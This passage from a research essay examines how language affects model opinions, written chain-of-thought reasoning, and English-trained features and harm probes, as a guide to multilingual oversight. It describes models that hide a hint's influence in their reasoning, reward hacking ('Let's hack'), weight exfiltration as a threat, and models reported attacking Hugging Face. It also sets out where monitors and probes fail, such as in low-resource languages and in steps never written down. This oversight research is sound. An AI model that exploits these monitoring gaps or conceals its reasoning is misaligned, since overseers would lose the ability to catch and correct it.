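The simplest explanation is that models learn different things from the text in each language. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) provides direct evidence of this for facts. Within each language, a model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in its training text. In Russian, it was almost always right about facts that appeared more than a thousand times. Differences between the texts in each language could also explain why models from different companies share a pattern of opinions, since developers train on much of the same web text. Anthropic suggests that the amount and kind of text may affect Claude's manner, for example if professional writing makes up more of the text in some languages, but it hasn't traced the differences to particular data.

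When a model can recall a fact in one language but not another, the best explanation is a failure inside the model, because researchers have repaired some of these failures without teaching it anything new. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment for opinions. Researchers could copy the internal state for "gender equality" from an English prompt into a Thai one and see whether the neutral point moves. If it did, that would mean the model had been representing the Thai phrase differently. If it didn't, the difference would have to arise later, when the model generates its answer.

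Models might also adapt their answers to the likely reader. This is sometimes what we want, since the right answer to a question about the voting age, for example, depends on the country. But the evidence that models' opinions follow those of their readers is weak. Amayuelas and colleagues found no more alignment with cultural values than chance would produce. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's moral judgments with public surveys and found that the judgments varied by language but didn't preserve the real differences between countries. The magazine The Argument found that models tend to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't hold them.

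Differences in manner are more plausibly adaptation, because politeness conventions vary between languages. A Hindi reader may expect a warmer tone. The warmth becomes a problem if it hides a flaw in the business plan that Claude would have pointed out in Russian.

### What a test in English measures

Whichever explanation is right, a test in English samples the model's behaviour in only one language. Adding English prompts makes the result more precise but no more representative of other languages. The figures from Amayuelas and colleagues give a rough idea of when to add a language instead. If wording accounts for 88% of the variation, averaging over n differently worded prompts reduces its contribution to 88/n. The language effect stays at about 7.4% regardless of the number of English prompts. The two are about equal at 12 prompts, and beyond that a tester who wants to know how a model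 behaves worldwide would generally learn more by adding a language.

One prompt per language would not be enough, because the tester could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language. Amayuelas and colleagues recommend testing every combination of language and topic and reporting the results for each language. A second, independent translation of the prompts would help separate the two effects. The same precautions apply to tests of refusals and written reasoning, where a difference between languages could matter more for safety than a shift in tone.

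## Can an overseer rely on written reasoning when its language changes?

Written reasoning is the easiest part of a model's work to oversee, because anyone who knows the language can read it. But a model may reason in English about a Japanese question, switch to Chinese partway through, or write in Swahili because the user does. A good translator could handle the change in wording, but the language could also affect the answer and how much of the work behind it the model writes down.

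### Reasoning as input

A model reads back every token it writes, so the language of its reasoning can influence what it does next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, work through 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. They then gave the model a problem in one language with its own reasoning about the same problem in another, and asked for the answer straight away.

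The model solved 87% of the Telugu problems using reasoning it had written in Chinese, but only 40% of the Chinese problems using reasoning it had written in Telugu. It had evidently reasoned much better in Chinese, and the quality of the written reasoning affected its answers.

The researchers used Google Translate to put the reasoning into English, so that they could separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its language. The model usually answered more questions correctly when given the English translation of Swahili or Telugu reasoning than when given the original, although the content was meant to be the same. It therefore seems to make better use of English text, though the translation may have helped by fixing some garbled sentences.

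A model that writes its reasoning in English does not necessarily do its hidden computation in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studies s1, a family of models made by training Qwen2.5 on 1,000 English examples of long reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5 nearly always responded in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained worked examples in English. Afterwards it reasoned mainly in English. The 1,000 examples changed the language it wrote in almost completely, but they are unlikely to have rebuilt the concepts the model learned in its original training.

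The reverse inference also fails, because a model that reasons in French may still have English words in its middle layers. Schut and colleagues found such words when models wrote ordinary French sentences. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* compares Qwen3-8B's average internal states as it reasoned about the same English questions in 15 languages. The averages stayed apart in all the layers shown, and Chinese, French, Spanish and German were closer to English than Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were. But like Martins and Dunn's language centres, these are averages, so their separation doesn't show that the model solved the problems differently in each language.

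### Why read it at all?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the main case for monitoring. It proposes automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that developers can block the action or investigate. It gives two reasons to expect this to work: models sometimes need to write their reasoning down, and they often do so even when they don't.

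The need comes from the way a transformer is built. Within one pass, information never moves from higher layers back down to lower ones. Suppose a model has L layers and a problem requires a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model can fit at most L layers' worth of such steps into the chain before it has to write something. The written token then enters at the first layer, and the chain can continue. With T tokens, the longest possible chain is

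L × T

layers long. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens could chain 80,000 layers of computation, but the chain would have to pass through a written token at least once every 80 layers.

In Llama 2, a token carries at most 15 bits of information, while each internal vector has thousands of numbers. A long calculation therefore has to leave many intermediate results in the text. People can usually understand those results because models learn to write from human text. This argument applies equally to reasoning in English, Chinese or Swahili.

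Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, would require long planning. That would give a monitor a chance to see the plan. Models have also written remarks like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, though they may not have needed to write them down. Such remarks are more fragile evidence than long plans, since further training could remove the habit of writing them without making the model less capable.

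Even when a task requires written reasoning, a model may write down only the innocent part. Some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding models for reasoning that looks good could make it a less accurate account of how they reach their decisions.

### Answers that come before the explanation

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its written reasoning a model needs by cutting the reasoning short in 11 languages. They used three Qwen models trained on R1's output, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its full reasoning in the language of the question. They then kept only the first part of the reasoning (0% of the sentences, 10%, 20% and so on) and made the model answer immediately.

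A correct answer at 20% could mean that the model had already worked it out internally, or simply that the answer was in the first 20% of the text. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues checked whether the right number appeared in the part they kept. Let a(r) be the share of problems the model gets right with a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) the share of those for which the text already contains the answer. Their latent reasoning score is

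LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

If the model solves 60% of problems at some cut-off, and a quarter of those answers are already in the text, that cut-off contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The score averages this over all cut-offs. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, on school maths and on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder competition:

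| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths: average accuracy over all cut-offs | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| School maths: latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| AIME: average accuracy over all cut-offs | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| AIME: latent reasoning score | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On school maths, the model could often give the right answer well before writing it. With no reasoning, it got about 20% of the problems right on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. On AIME, it rarely had the right answer early in any language.

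When the model solves a school maths problem in Swahili, it doesn't seem to depend on having written the answer down any more than it does in English. It gave 71% of its correct answers in English, and 79% in Swahili, before they appeared in the text. We calculated these shares by dividing Liu and colleagues' hidden reasoning score for each language by the model's accuracy in that language. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is much weaker in languages with little training text. Their scores do fall in those languages, but a model that gets fewer answers right must also get fewer right early.

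Models may have seen these problems in training, so some early answers may come from memory. To test this, the researchers took problems that a model had solved without any reasoning and changed one number in each. The largest model still gave the old answer in at least one attempt on 27–47% of the edited problems, depending on the language. When it could reason in writing first, the share fell to 16–26%. These figures are slightly inflated because about a tenth of the edited problems kept the same correct answer. Memory explains a good part of the early success, but probably not most of it.

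Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model follows similar internal steps in different languages. Using the logit lens, they found that the right answer rose in rank across the layers in much the same way in every language. The model's internal states were closer to those for the English version of a problem in languages with plenty of training text, including Chinese and Russian, than in Telugu. In German, the states stayed similar to the English ones even when the model answered wrongly, while in Thai they were more similar when it answered correctly.

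They interpret this as a path centred on English. It fits the earlier evidence of shared concepts biased towards English, but it adds less than it may seem. The answers are numbers, written the same way in every language tested, so the lens couldn't have shown an English stage. The reasoning also contains many of the same digits and formulas in each language, which could make the states similar even if English plays no role.

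If a model could already give its answer a fifth of the way through its written reasoning, it didn't need the rest of the text to reach that answer. The remaining sentences might check the answer, explain it to the reader, or justify it in a way that has little to do with the real reason. A monitor that finds nothing wrong in them therefore provides little evidence about why the model chose that answer. However, the cut-off test forces the model to answer early, so it shows only what the model could have answered at that point, and the model might still have changed its answer if it had continued.

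Difficulty affected the score more than language did in these tests. In English, the score fell from 0.53 on school maths to 0.06 on AIME, while switching from English to Swahili on school maths lowered it only to 0.30. The drop on harder problems is encouraging for monitoring, since overseers most want to see the reasoning behind difficult problems. But a problem that is hard for a 32-billion-parameter model may be easy for a frontier one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that frontier models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring.

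Training also affects when the answer appears. Nemotron-32B, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), often wrote the correct answer in the first 20% of its sentences. Its latent reasoning score for English school maths was only 0.11, although its average accuracy was 0.88. An early written answer is easier to oversee than a hidden one, but most of the text still comes after the model has its answer.

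### Making a model stick to one language

DeepSeek's first attempt at R1, the model it released in January 2025, often switched between languages in its reasoning. This earlier model, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct answers and for following a set format, which gave it no reason to write in a way that people could follow. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. The company reported that this slightly reduced performance, but accepted the loss because the result was easier to read.

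A model may mix languages because it is interpreting the question, not because it is confused. When s1 reasoned about questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese, at least 92.5% of its sentences were entirely in English. In most of the others, the model quoted a phrase from the question and worked out what it meant. In one Japanese problem, a robe takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that much white, and the model had to find the total. It quoted the Japanese phrase for "half that much", worked out that it referred to the blue fibre, and considered how a different wording would have changed the total. A monitor that reads only English could follow the arithmetic but would have to trust the model's reading of the Japanese.

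Users may want reasoning in their own language so that they can check it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, compared two ways of getting it. They either asked for the language in the prompt or also started the reasoning themselves, with a sentence in that language. These are the averages over 11 languages for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output:

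| Test | Reasoning in the requested language: asked / started | Correct answers: asked / started |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.0% / 98.8% | 70.2% / 71.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.3% / 96.6% | 40.3% / 33.4% |
| AIME | 46.3% / 97.9% | 25.5% / 17.0% |

On AIME, the opening sentence made the model use the right language almost every time, but the model gave a third fewer correct answers. Its accuracy on school maths didn't fall. When Qi and colleagues only asked for French, the model nearly always reasoned in English, and when they asked for Japanese, it mostly reasoned in Chinese. English and Chinese were the main languages of its reasoning data. The researchers also trained a smaller model on as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. This helped it keep to the language but didn't remove the loss of accuracy.

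The drop in accuracy from making a model reason in the language of the question depends on that language as well as the task. When *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* used its strictest method to keep s1's largest model reasoning in the question's language, accuracy on school maths fell from 91.2% to 90.5% in high-resource languages, and from 80.8% to 73.4% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) also finds that models given a question in the user's language do worse when they reason in that language than when they reason in English. The gap is wider on tasks that take many steps.

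Reasoning in a weak language is only part of the problem. The s1 study also tried every combination of question language and reasoning language on its 14-billion-parameter model. For English and Swahili, the percentages of correct answers were:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Swahili question | 59.6 | 44.4 |

Switching the reasoning to Swahili lowered the score by 10 to 15 points, while switching the question lowered it by 35 to 40, so the model's main difficulty was understanding the Swahili question. This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues' model did so well on Telugu problems when it was given its reasoning from Chinese, since that reasoning already contained a correct interpretation of the problem.

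If an overseer translates a model's reasoning afterward, the translation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't change the original computation. Telling the model to reason in English instead produces new reasoning, and perhaps a different answer from the one a Swahili-speaking user would have received.

### When English isn't the best choice

On average, s1 was most accurate when it reasoned in English (84.4%), just ahead of French (83.7%) and German (83.2%). But it did best on English questions when it reasoned in Chinese (96.8%, against 94.4% in English), on Chinese questions when it reasoned in Russian, and on Japanese questions when it reasoned in French or Thai. Some of these leads are probably luck, because each winner was the best of 11 languages and, with 250 problems, a lead of 2.4 points is only six problems.

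Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* because their study includes a training experiment. They first tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of school maths. Its Chinese responses were more accurate on average than its English ones, and it often did better when it could choose the language than when it had to use English.

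They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 18,140 maths problems in ten languages. For each problem it wrote five responses, four in randomly chosen languages and one in a language of its choice. Each response earned a reward r for a correct answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The training made a response more or less likely according to how it compared with the others in its group:

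A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If only the Chinese response is right, it gets a positive A and the others get a negative one. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model similarly on the multilingual problems, but with responses only in English. On four English tests, the original model averaged 63.9%, the copy with English responses 66.8%, and the copy with mixed languages 70.6%. Llama3-8B gained less from mixing languages, rising from 46.9% to 48.6%.

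Wu, Wei and colleagues suggest that language changes the model's internal paths of reasoning. Their results fit this idea, but the experiment didn't test it because it measured only the answers. Using different languages may instead just produce more varied attempts, which makes the training more likely to include a good one.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity* supports the point about variety. It collects 15 English answers to each open-ended question for every reasoning language. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct, compared with an average of 36.0% when it reasoned in other languages. Across four models, the gain was between 5.3 and 7.7 points, and it tended to be larger for languages in which the model's internal states were farther from those for English. Answer quality, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, fell by one to two points out of 100.

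When overseers test a model by sampling it many times with all the reasoning in English, they may see a narrower range of answers than the model would give to users around the world, even when every answer is in English.

### Does the answer depend on the text?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. One way to test this is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, did this with four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They changed one word of the reasoning to its opposite, replaced all of the reasoning with dots, kept only the first third, or rewrote most of it. Then they measured the drop

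Δ log p = log z − log z′

where z is the probability of the model's original answer with the reasoning intact, and z′ is its probability after the change.

On questions that mainly require knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, models relied more on their written reasoning in languages with less training data. Reversing a single word in that reasoning noticeably changed the answer's probability for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. On questions that require working something out, such as algebra and formal logic, reversing a word produced no such trend.

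Resck and colleagues attribute this to recall. In English, a model may recall which religion a festival belongs to and give that answer regardless of its written reasoning. In Yoruba, it may not be able to recall the fact, so its answer has to depend on what it has written. Algebra has to be worked out in any language. The same model made the changes for both kinds of question, so if it had simply damaged Yoruba text more than English, the algebra answers should have become more sensitive in Yoruba too.

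Models relied more on their written reasoning in languages where they were less confident. Within a single language, however, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for others. So an overseer can't treat low confidence in a single answer as a sign that the model followed its written reasoning.

Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have tested it least. That is possible, but only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% in English, so the results cover a selected part of what the models wrote. Relying more on the written reasoning also isn't always better, because a model that follows its reasoning into an obvious mistake scores as more faithful than one that notices the mistake and corrects it.

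The same problem affects an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on school maths. They changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and counted how often the model gave the wrong number as its answer:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on R1's output, 32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama trained on R1's output, 70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
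| Qwen3, 32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The first model copied the error much less often in English than in any other language. The figures for Chinese and Swahili were nearly the same, so copying didn't rise steadily as training text became scarcer. Qwen3 almost never copied the error in any of these languages. The researchers suspect that it had seen the problems in training, in which case it could answer from memory regardless of its written reasoning. The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of language.

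Another test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the model's written reasoning discloses that the hint was used. *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, reports such tests on 16 models in 13 languages. When a model chose the hinted answer, its reasoning did not honestly describe the hint's influence in 95.9% of cases on average. This is compatible with Resck and colleagues' findings, because a model's answer can depend on every sentence it wrote even if none of them mentions the hint that led to that answer.

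The figure counts only cases where the model chose the hinted answer, so it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a replication with 11 models, Dhoot found that models often followed simple hints without saying so. With hints that required some calculation, this happened about as often as it would by chance. That fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write down the harder steps.

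An overseer most needs to know how often a monitor catches a misbehaving model in each language. None of these studies measures this, and no such figures seem to exist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a possible starting point. It uses a language model to grade reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what the answer depends on). Researchers could run the same grading in Swahili and Yoruba, but they would first have to check that the grader understands those languages as well as it understands English.

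### More computation between the words

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called recurrent depth improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra, but would also make less of its thinking visible. A model that uses recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token.

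This changes the limit behind Korbak and colleagues' argument. If a model has L layers and runs a block of B of them R times, the longest chain of computation between two tokens is

L + (R − 1) × B

layers long. Take an imaginary model with 80 layers that repeats a block of 40. Running the block three times gives 80 + 2 × 40 = 160, twice the usual depth. Running it 50 times gives 2,040, about as much as an ordinary 80-layer model could chain together while writing 25 tokens. An overseer could have read those 25 tokens, but now sees only one. The repeated block also passes on the full vector instead of a single token.

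OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that Astra stays well short of this. 吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Pachocki put the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the imaginary model, that would allow three runs of the block but not 50. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, adds that Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such architectural changes, and that he promised to share more about Astra's design later.

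If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's written reasoning may be nearly as informative as that of earlier models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was unsure whether it was much worse, but warned that many more repetitions would destroy monitoring. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried mainly that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

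Reasoning steps that a model never writes down are a more serious problem for a monitor than reasoning in an unfamiliar language. If the investigators had found the agents' reasoning in Swahili, they could have hired a translator, compared several translations, or gone back to the logs once better tools were available. None of this would work for unwritten steps, so they would have to read the models' hidden states directly, which is much harder than reading text.

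*Monitorability Is Trainable* makes a similar distinction. Monitoring can fail because the text lacks the relevant information, because readers can't understand it, or because the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. The paper describes missing information as a particularly acute problem because no monitor can make up for it. A change of language mostly makes the text harder to understand and the monitor more likely to err. It can also affect what the model writes down, as the results for Yoruba suggest, but the monitor still has text to examine.

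Developers may be able to counteract some of the loss by training models to write reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour. In the same paper, this worked whether or not the models' reasoning had become less informative. It is unclear how well the improvement would survive further training, especially as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down.

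## Can features and probes interpreted in English be trusted in other languages?

For steps that a model never writes down, an overseer's main tools are features, which have labels such as "threats", and probes, which score internal states for properties such as harmfulness. Researchers have mostly labelled features and trained probes on English text. Anyone who uses them on a Swahili conversation assumes that the labels are still accurate and the scores still measure the same property.

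### How a feature gets its label

A sparse autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the passages that activate the feature most. A person or another language model then reads these passages and describes what they have in common. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) also mentions intervening on the feature to see how the output changes, but reading passages is easier.

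A feature's label depends heavily on the text collection. Suppose a feature responds equally strongly to water in any language, and 95% of the collection is in English. The chance that the 20 passages that activate it most are all in English is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the collection is 99% English, the chance is 82%. Someone who reads those 20 passages may well label the feature as the English word "water" rather than the concept. An overseer who trusts this label will wrongly expect the feature to be inactive in Swahili.

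The opposite mistake, labeling a feature too broadly, is more dangerous. Suppose a feature responds to all kinds of threats in English, both blunt and polite, but not to threats in Thai. If the 20 passages that activate it most are all English threats, "threats" would seem a good label. An overseer who relied on that label would miss a threat in a Thai conversation because the feature would be inactive. Reading more English passages would not reveal the problem.

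Three short texts are enough to tell these cases apart:

| Text | Feature for the English word | Feature for the concept, in English only | Feature for the concept in any language |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She drank some water" | Active | Active | Active |
| "The lake froze overnight" | Inactive | Active | Active |
| A Swahili sentence with "maji" (water) | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Real features are less clear-cut than this. A feature may respond to threats written in Thai at half strength, so those threats would never appear among the passages that activate it most.

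### What sparse autoencoders find across languages

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that belong to one language. They ran 100 sentences, each translated into ten languages, through two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature and language, they calculated

ν = (mean activity in this language) − (mean activity in the other nine)

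The sentences had the same content in every language, so a high ν reflects the language rather than the topic. For most languages, one feature had a much higher ν than the rest.

Features for particular languages also respond to the surrounding language, so a label like "Spanish words" would be too narrow for the top Spanish feature. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun, and replaced the noun with its translation. The Spanish feature was barely active on a French or Korean noun by itself. When the same noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active and the feature for the noun's own language became less active.

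Removing a language's top two features from the residual stream made the model much worse at predicting text in that language, and far less so in other languages. But removing French features also affected Spanish in some layers of the smaller Gemma model. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

The formula allows this. For example, a feature with a mean activity of 40 in French, 30 in Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages would have a ν of 40 − 30/9 = 36.7 for French and 30 − 40/9 = 25.6 for Spanish. Someone who looked only at the French ranking would label it "French", although it responds to something the two languages share.

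An autoencoder's training text also affects which features are available to label. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) notes that most autoencoders are trained only on English text. To test how much this matters, the paper trains two sets of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with everything else kept the same. It then uses the features to make the models answer in a chosen language.

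The multilingual set gave better control over the language and better text with Gemma on every measure reported, in both translation and summarisation, but the gains with Llama were smaller. The researchers also found that the features in an older, public set of autoencoders for Llama separated languages less well than the model's own internal states did, so the autoencoders had lost information that the model had.

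The paper's explanation is that common English features crowd out the rarer features of other languages. This is plausible, but the experiment mainly tested control over the output language, so it is weak evidence about whether a "threats" feature detects threats written in Thai. Each training run was also short, at about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language.

Translations can also help to isolate what a feature reading is about. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, used ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations. Reference data identified 174 pairs of matching concepts, such as "author" in two different ontologies. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a description of each concept in English and again in French or Chinese. They kept only the features that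 were active in both versions and averaged their activity. Then they measured how well the similarity between two concepts' features predicted whether the concepts matched:

| Description | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

These are correlations, so 1 would be perfect. Averaging helped in all four cases, though hardly at all for long descriptions in French. It isn't clear that translation caused the improvement. Keeping only the features that two versions share would remove some noise even if both were in English, and O'Reilly and colleagues didn't try an English paraphrase.

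The labels of the surviving features are a reason for caution. Three features remained for "author" in English and Chinese, and their automatic labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N", none of which relates to authors. The labels may describe only the passages that activated the features most. But at least one of the features is in the model's first layer, where a feature for authorship would be surprising regardless of its label.

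### Do probes trained in English work elsewhere?

Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive case (a harmful prompt, say) above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every positive case ranks above every negative one.

Some probes appear to work well outside the language they were trained on. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the honest and deceptive prompts were equally long. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes for detecting false statements on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Across three models, probes trained on English or Hindi scored between 0.876 and 0.991, and the Hindi probes did better than the English ones in every comparison.

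A perfect score may partly reflect an easy test. Across the 2,000 deception probes compared in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or choice of layer. A probe that works on one kind of lie in five languages might still fail on another kind in English. The four languages in *Rift* also have plenty of training text.

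Probes for grammatical agreement also transfer worse between languages whose grammars differ more. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained these probes in 17 languages, tested each on the other 16, and found a correlation of −0.66 between grammatical distance and transfer. In four languages, the probe was no better than chance even on its own language, so its failure to transfer is not evidence about whether the model shares a representation of agreement across languages.

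The most detailed evidence concerns harmfulness, and two studies from 2026 disagree about it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, averaged a model's internal states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a harmfulness direction v. The score of a prompt with internal state h is then

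s = h · v

They tested this on three models and 23 languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model usually answered harmful requests. They concluded that models often have the information needed to refuse in a low-resource language but fail to act on it.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the harmless prompts made such tests too easy. If the harmful prompts are all demands for something dangerous and the harmless ones are ordinary instructions, a probe can tell them apart by style. In Balani and Panda's own easy test, prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688. For a harder test they used XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. They trained probes on English only and applied them to machine translations:

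| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy test | Qwen2.5-7B, hard test | Aya Expanse 8B, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, the probe went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing.

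Poor translation could explain some of this. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese came out about equally well, yet AUROC fell five to ten times as much for Telugu as for the other two between the two tests. But this check could miss a problem specific to the hard prompts. A harmless request such as how to kill a Python process depends on a double meaning in English. A literal translation might refer only to actual killing, and translating it back would hide the error by restoring the original wording. The paper also at one point describes its 200 harmful prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, which is probably a slip but leaves some doubt about the set-up.

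Tokenization may also explain part of the drop in AUROC. Qwen's tokenizer used 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English prompt, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. But it used 5.3 in Hindi, slightly more than in Amharic, and Hindi's AUROC fell much less than Amharic's. Nine languages besides English are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues showed that some information about harm survives in low-resource languages, and Balani and Panda showed that it may not be enough for difficult cases. *Minionese* (2026) reported intermediate results. Its harmfulness probes performed worse in languages with less training text, but they failed to detect harm only in some of the languages with the least.

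Training a probe on more languages doesn't always improve its multilingual performance. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a harm probe on ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, with 6,000 examples in each. Average AUROC on the paper's multilingual test fell by 0.006. The score rose for one of the four models and fell for the other three.

### When the same threshold misses more

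A monitor needs both a score and a threshold to raise an alarm. Suppose that in English, a probe's scores average 5 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones, and that both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.36 would catch about 95% of harmful prompts and raise a false alarm on about 9% of harmless ones.

In another language, the feature behind the score is weaker. Harmful prompts average only 3.88, and the English threshold catches 70 of 100. Lowering the threshold to 2.24 brings this back to 95, but the cost depends on what has happened to the harmless prompts:

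| Language and threshold | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 3.36 | 95 | 9 | 0.98 |
| All scores lower, 3.36 | 70 | 1 | 0.98 |
| All scores lower, 2.24 | 95 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Only harmful scores lower, 3.36 | 70 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Only harmful scores lower, 2.24 | 95 | 41 | 0.91 |

If all the scores have dropped by the same amount, recalibration fixes the problem completely. If only the harmful scores have dropped, the two groups overlap more, and no threshold can match the monitor's performance in English. An overseer who counts only missed cases can't tell these situations apart, because both produce 70 missed cases before recalibration. Even with an AUROC of 0.91, a monitor that flags 41% of harmless conversations would be useless in practice.

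Aziz and colleagues found shifts of this kind. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts scored lower on average, though still mostly above harmless ones. One or two examples of each in the target language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

They then built a classifier that reads ten directions instead of one. When it judged a prompt harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's internal state, and otherwise they removed it. This table shows the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over six low-resource languages:

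| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Llama, a classifier without examples in the target language was worse than no intervention. With them, it was much better.

The models still answered many harmful prompts. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of these prompts, but the model answered them anyway, so a better threshold wouldn't have helped. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were the classifier's mistakes. Aziz and colleagues say calibration would address most of those, but the classifier had already been calibrated. Lowering its threshold further would catch more harmful prompts, but it would also flag more harmless ones if the two groups'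 scores overlap.

### Words from the Jacobian lens in safety audits

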